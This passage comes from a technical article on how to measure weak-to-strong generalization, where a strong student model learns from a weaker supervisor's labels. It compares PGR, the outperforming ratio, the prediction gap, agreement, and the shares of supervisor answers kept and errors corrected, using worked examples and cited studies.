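When the ceiling scores below the supervisor, a value above 100% means that the student did worse than both. On AMC, a set of competition problems, the supervisor of another 14-billion-parameter student scored 65.0%, the ceiling 60.0% and the student 57.5%. The formula gives this student 150%, the highest value for any student of that size. This also distorts the student's average. Across five benchmarks, its mean accuracy was 49.88%, slightly below its supervisor's 50.47%, but its mean reasoning gap recovered was 52.62%. AMC alone contributed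 30 of those percentage points. The ceiling's mean accuracy was 54.71%, so applying the formula to the mean accuracies gives about −14%.

This ceiling may be closer to the strong model's best performance, but it isn't matched to the student, because the two differ in training method as well as labels.

### The outperforming ratio

*Discrepancies are Virtue* turns its comparison between the student and a strong model trained directly on the few correct labels into a measure, the outperforming ratio:

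outperforming ratio = excess risk of the strong model trained on the few correct labels / excess risk of the student

If the lowest possible error is zero, excess risk equals the error rate, and the ratio in the running example is 22/20 = 1.1. A value above 1 means the weak labels were worth using. If direct training had reached 82% accuracy, the ratio would be 18/20 = 0.9, but PGR would be the same.

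The two measures also disagree in the paper's mathematical model. In the earlier example, the supervisor has 200 dimensions, the student has 100, and there are 1,000 weak labels. If there are also 400 correct labels and the overlap is 90, the paper's error formulas give a PGR of 0.53 but an outperforming ratio of only 0.66. If the overlap is 10, they give a PGR of 0.92 and a ratio of 2.3. In the simulations, students also beat their supervisors but not the directly trained strong model when the overlap was high, while at the low overlap they could beat both until there were enough correct labels for direct training to do better.

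The ratio can be computed without a ceiling, and its denominator is the student's error, which is rarely as close to zero as the gap in PGR's denominator can be. It is still noisy. On 1,000 questions, the two-point lead in the running example is only about one standard error if the errors are independent.

The ratio's exact size is harder to interpret than whether it is above 1. Unlike PGR, the ratio changes when every error rate falls by the same amount. If 10% of the test labels were impossible to predict, the excess risks would be 12% and 10%, and the ratio would be 1.2 instead of 1.1. With real data, the lowest possible error is usually unknown. For the face photographs, the researchers estimated errors from the test labels, so any noise in the recorded ages would move the ratio closer to 1.

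The ratio also depends heavily on the number of correct labels. In the usual experiment, the supervisor trains on half the dataset with correct labels. A strong model trained on that half would do about as well as the ceiling, so the ratio in the running example would be about 10/20, or 0.5, and almost any student with a PGR below 1 would fail. That comparison would be unfair, because the supervisor's training stands in for what people know, and the strong model isn't supposed to have access to the labels used in it. The ratio is better suited to a real project with a few hundred expert labels.

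### Averages over several supervisors

All these measures are defined for a single supervisor. When Cui and colleagues trained a student on labels from several supervisors, they calculated its PGR against each one and reported the mean. If the student in the running example had a second supervisor that scored 60%, its two PGRs would be 0.50 and 0.67. The reported PGR would therefore rise from 0.50 to 0.58, even if the second supervisor's labels had no effect on the student.

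Adding a stronger supervisor has the opposite effect, lowering PGR even when the student's accuracy stays the same. On SciQ, a set of science questions, a student trained by three supervisors and another trained by five both scored 83.1%, but their reported PGRs were 0.661 and 0.627, respectively. The two extra supervisors were more accurate than the first three, so they raised the average supervisor accuracy, which PGR uses as its zero point.

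Mean PGR can also be positive when the student is worse than some of its supervisors. In the slot-filling task, one method with five supervisors scored 0.671, with a mean PGR of 0.037. Two of the supervisors scored 0.676 and 0.680. Measured against the better of these two, the student's PGR is about −0.13.

The mean fairly describes how the student compares with a typical supervisor. A better zero point for testing whether the student learned more than its supervisors knew would be the accuracy of the best supervisor or of the supervisors' combined labels. Combined labels could be more accurate than any one supervisor's, since Cui and colleagues found that their supervisors agreed on only about 75% of the SciQ questions.

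### The prediction gap

A student can have the same accuracy as the ceiling and still give different answers. Xue, Li and Mirzasoleiman (2025), in *Representations Shape Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, compare the outputs themselves. For each input, they take the difference between the student's output and the ceiling's, square it, and average the squares:

prediction gap = average of (student's output − ceiling's output)²

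The measure is 0 if the two models always give the same output. On a yes-or-no test with outputs of 1 and 0, it is the share of questions on which they disagree. In the running example, PGR is 0.5, but that share could be anywhere from 10% to 30%. It is 10% if the student makes all of the ceiling's mistakes plus others of its own, and 30% if the two never make the same mistake.

Calculating the prediction gap doesn't require correct labels for the test questions, but training the ceiling model still requires correct labels. The measure also leaves out the supervisor, so it doesn't show whether the student improved on the supervisor's labels.

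*Zero Gap Is Not Restoration* (2026) is about attempts to remove the unfair advantage that models gain from seeing a benchmark's questions in training. If an attempt lowers performance too much on half the questions and too little on the other half, the average can match that of a model that never saw the questions, even though performance on every question still differs. The paper therefore averages the absolute difference on each question. A PGR of 1 can also hide differences between individual answers. If the student and the ceiling both score 90% on a yes-or-no test, they may still disagree on up to 20% of the questions.

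Xue and colleagues also propose a measure that requires neither labels nor training a student. They use the two pretrained models' internal activity on unlabelled examples to estimate which patterns of answers each model could learn. They then measure how much the strong model could learn that the supervisor could not, written ‖Pₛ(I − P_w)‖. In their theory, these patterns are the supervisor's mistakes that the student copies, and a larger value allows a larger prediction gap.

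Xue and colleagues study errors that come from patterns the supervisor can't represent. For these errors, a supervisor that covers more of what the student can learn is better. *Discrepancies are Virtue* seems to contradict this, since less overlap between the models helps the student there, but its theory is mainly about errors from noisy training labels.

The measure was tested in three settings, each with one strong model as the student and many supervisors. The supervisors were 150 small models that predict properties of molecules, 22 models that convert text to numbers, and 28 language models supervising Qwen-7B on tasks from the original study. In all three settings, the measure correlated strongly with the student's error. Among the smaller language models, it predicted the error much better than the supervisor's size did.

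The measure could help someone choose a supervisor before doing any training. But it only ranks supervisors and doesn't give the student's accuracy. It also can't compare training methods, because it depends only on the pretrained models. Without labels, someone couldn't check whether its settings, such as how strong a pattern must be to count, suit the task.

### Answers kept and errors corrected

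The supervisor's answers are another natural comparison, and they show what the student did with its labels. Suppose that the student gets a share *a* right of the questions that the supervisor answered correctly, and a share *b* right of those that the supervisor got wrong. Every test question belongs to one of these two groups, so

S = W·a + (1 − W)·b

Subtracting W from both sides gives the student's gain:

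S − W = (1 − W)·b − W·(1 − a)

The first term is the supervisor's errors that the student corrected, and the second is the supervisor's correct answers that the student got wrong. PGR reflects only the difference between them, so all three students below have a PGR of 0.5 on a test of 1,000 yes-or-no questions.

| Correct answers kept (a) | Errors corrected (b) | Answers lost | Errors corrected, in questions | S | Agreement with supervisor |
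|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/3 | 0 | 100 | 80% | 90% |
| 0.95 | 0.45 | 35 | 135 | 80% | 83% |
| 0.80 | 0.80 | 140 | 240 | 80% | 62% |

The first student made no new mistakes, so replacing the supervisor with it would do no harm on this test. The last student is equally accurate whether its supervisor was right or wrong, so its mistakes are unrelated to the supervisor's. Someone using a student and its supervisor together might check every question on which the two disagree. They would find far more of the supervisor's errors with the last student than with the first, but would have to check 380 questions instead of 100.

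The formula also shows why it is hard to improve on a good supervisor. If the supervisor is right 95% of the time, a student that gets 1% of those cases wrong must correct 19% of the supervisor's errors to match its accuracy.

Reporting *a* and *b* for the ceiling as well would show where the student falls short. If the ceiling keeps 96% of the supervisor's correct answers and corrects 76% of its errors, then C = 90% and the second student in the table is 10 points behind. Of those points, 9.3 arise because the student corrects fewer errors than the ceiling, and only 0.7 because it keeps fewer correct answers. Reporting *a* and *b* for the prompted strong model would show how many of the corrections that model could already make before training.

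These shares need a labelled test set but no ceiling. They are noisier than accuracy because each uses only some of the questions. With W = 70% and 1,000 questions, the standard error of b = 0.45 is about 0.03. With W = 95%, there are only 50 errors to correct, and the standard error rises to 0.07.

### Agreement between student and supervisor

The last column of the table shows how often the student and the supervisor give the same answer. On a yes-or-no test, they agree when both are right or both are wrong:

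agreement = W·a + (1 − W)·(1 − b)

Together with W and S, agreement is enough to work out *a* and *b*. If A is the agreement, then

a = (A + S + W − 1) / (2W) and b = (1 − W + S − A) / (2(1 − W))

A paper on yes-or-no tasks could therefore report one extra number and let readers calculate both shares. This doesn't work when there are more than two possible answers, because both models can be wrong in different ways, such as by choosing different bad moves in chess.

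In 2023, Burns and colleagues measured agreement, which is how often the student gives the same answer as the supervisor. They also plotted it separately for questions the supervisor got right and questions it got wrong. With plain fine-tuning, agreement was consistently high on all three kinds of task and at every model size. On yes-or-no tests it often exceeded the supervisor's accuracy, which means that the student copied more errors from the supervisor than it made on questions the supervisor got right.

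Larger students copied fewer errors than smaller ones. This surprised the researchers, because a larger model has more capacity to reproduce its training labels, and they hadn't stopped training early in these runs. The trend was strongest on questions the supervisor got wrong. The researchers suggest that it may be hard for pretrained models to learn the errors of smaller pretrained models, at least with limited training data.

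The confidence term lowered agreement substantially, mainly because students copied fewer mistakes. This is better evidence for how the method works than its higher PGR, which could also have come from keeping more of the supervisor's correct answers. In a handful of the most successful cases, agreement fell below the student's accuracy. The formulas give this a simple meaning on yes-or-no tasks, since

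A − S = (1 − W)·(1 − 2b)

Agreement is below the student's accuracy only if *b* is more than one half, so those students corrected most of their supervisors' errors.

### The measures on the running example

In this table, R is the strong model's score after reinforcement learning. The outperforming ratio assumes that the lowest possible error is zero.

| Measure | Formula | Running example | What it leaves out |
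|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | S | 80% | How good the supervisor and ceiling are |
| Plain gain | S − W | 10 points | How much the student could have gained |
| Shortfall | C − S | 10 points | Whether the student beat its supervisor |
| Gain over the untrained model | S − Z | 5 points | How much the student could have gained |
| Normalized gain | (S − Z) / (100% − Z) | 0.20 | Whether a perfect score is possible |
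| PGR | (S − W) / (C − W) | 0.50 | What the strong model could already do |
| Supervision gap recovered, with weak labels | (S − Z) / (C − Z) | 0.33 | Whether the student beat its supervisor |
| Reasoning gap recovered | (S − W) / (R − W) | 0.40 if R = 95% | What the strong model could already do |
| Outperforming ratio | (100% − F) / (100% − S) | 1.1 | How close the student came to the ceiling |
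| Mean PGR over supervisors | Mean of (S − W) / (C − W) | 0.58 with a second supervisor at 60% | Whether the student beat the best supervisor |
| Prediction gap | Average squared difference from the ceiling's outputs | 0.10 to 0.30 | Whether the student beat its supervisor |
| Label-free measure | ‖Pₛ(I − P_w)‖ | Needs the models' internal activity | The student's accuracy and training method |
| Answers kept and errors corrected | a and b | 0.95 and 0.45, among other pairs | What the strong model could have learned from correct labels |
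| Agreement | W·a + (1 − W)·(1 − b) | 83% for that pair | Which model is right when they disagree |
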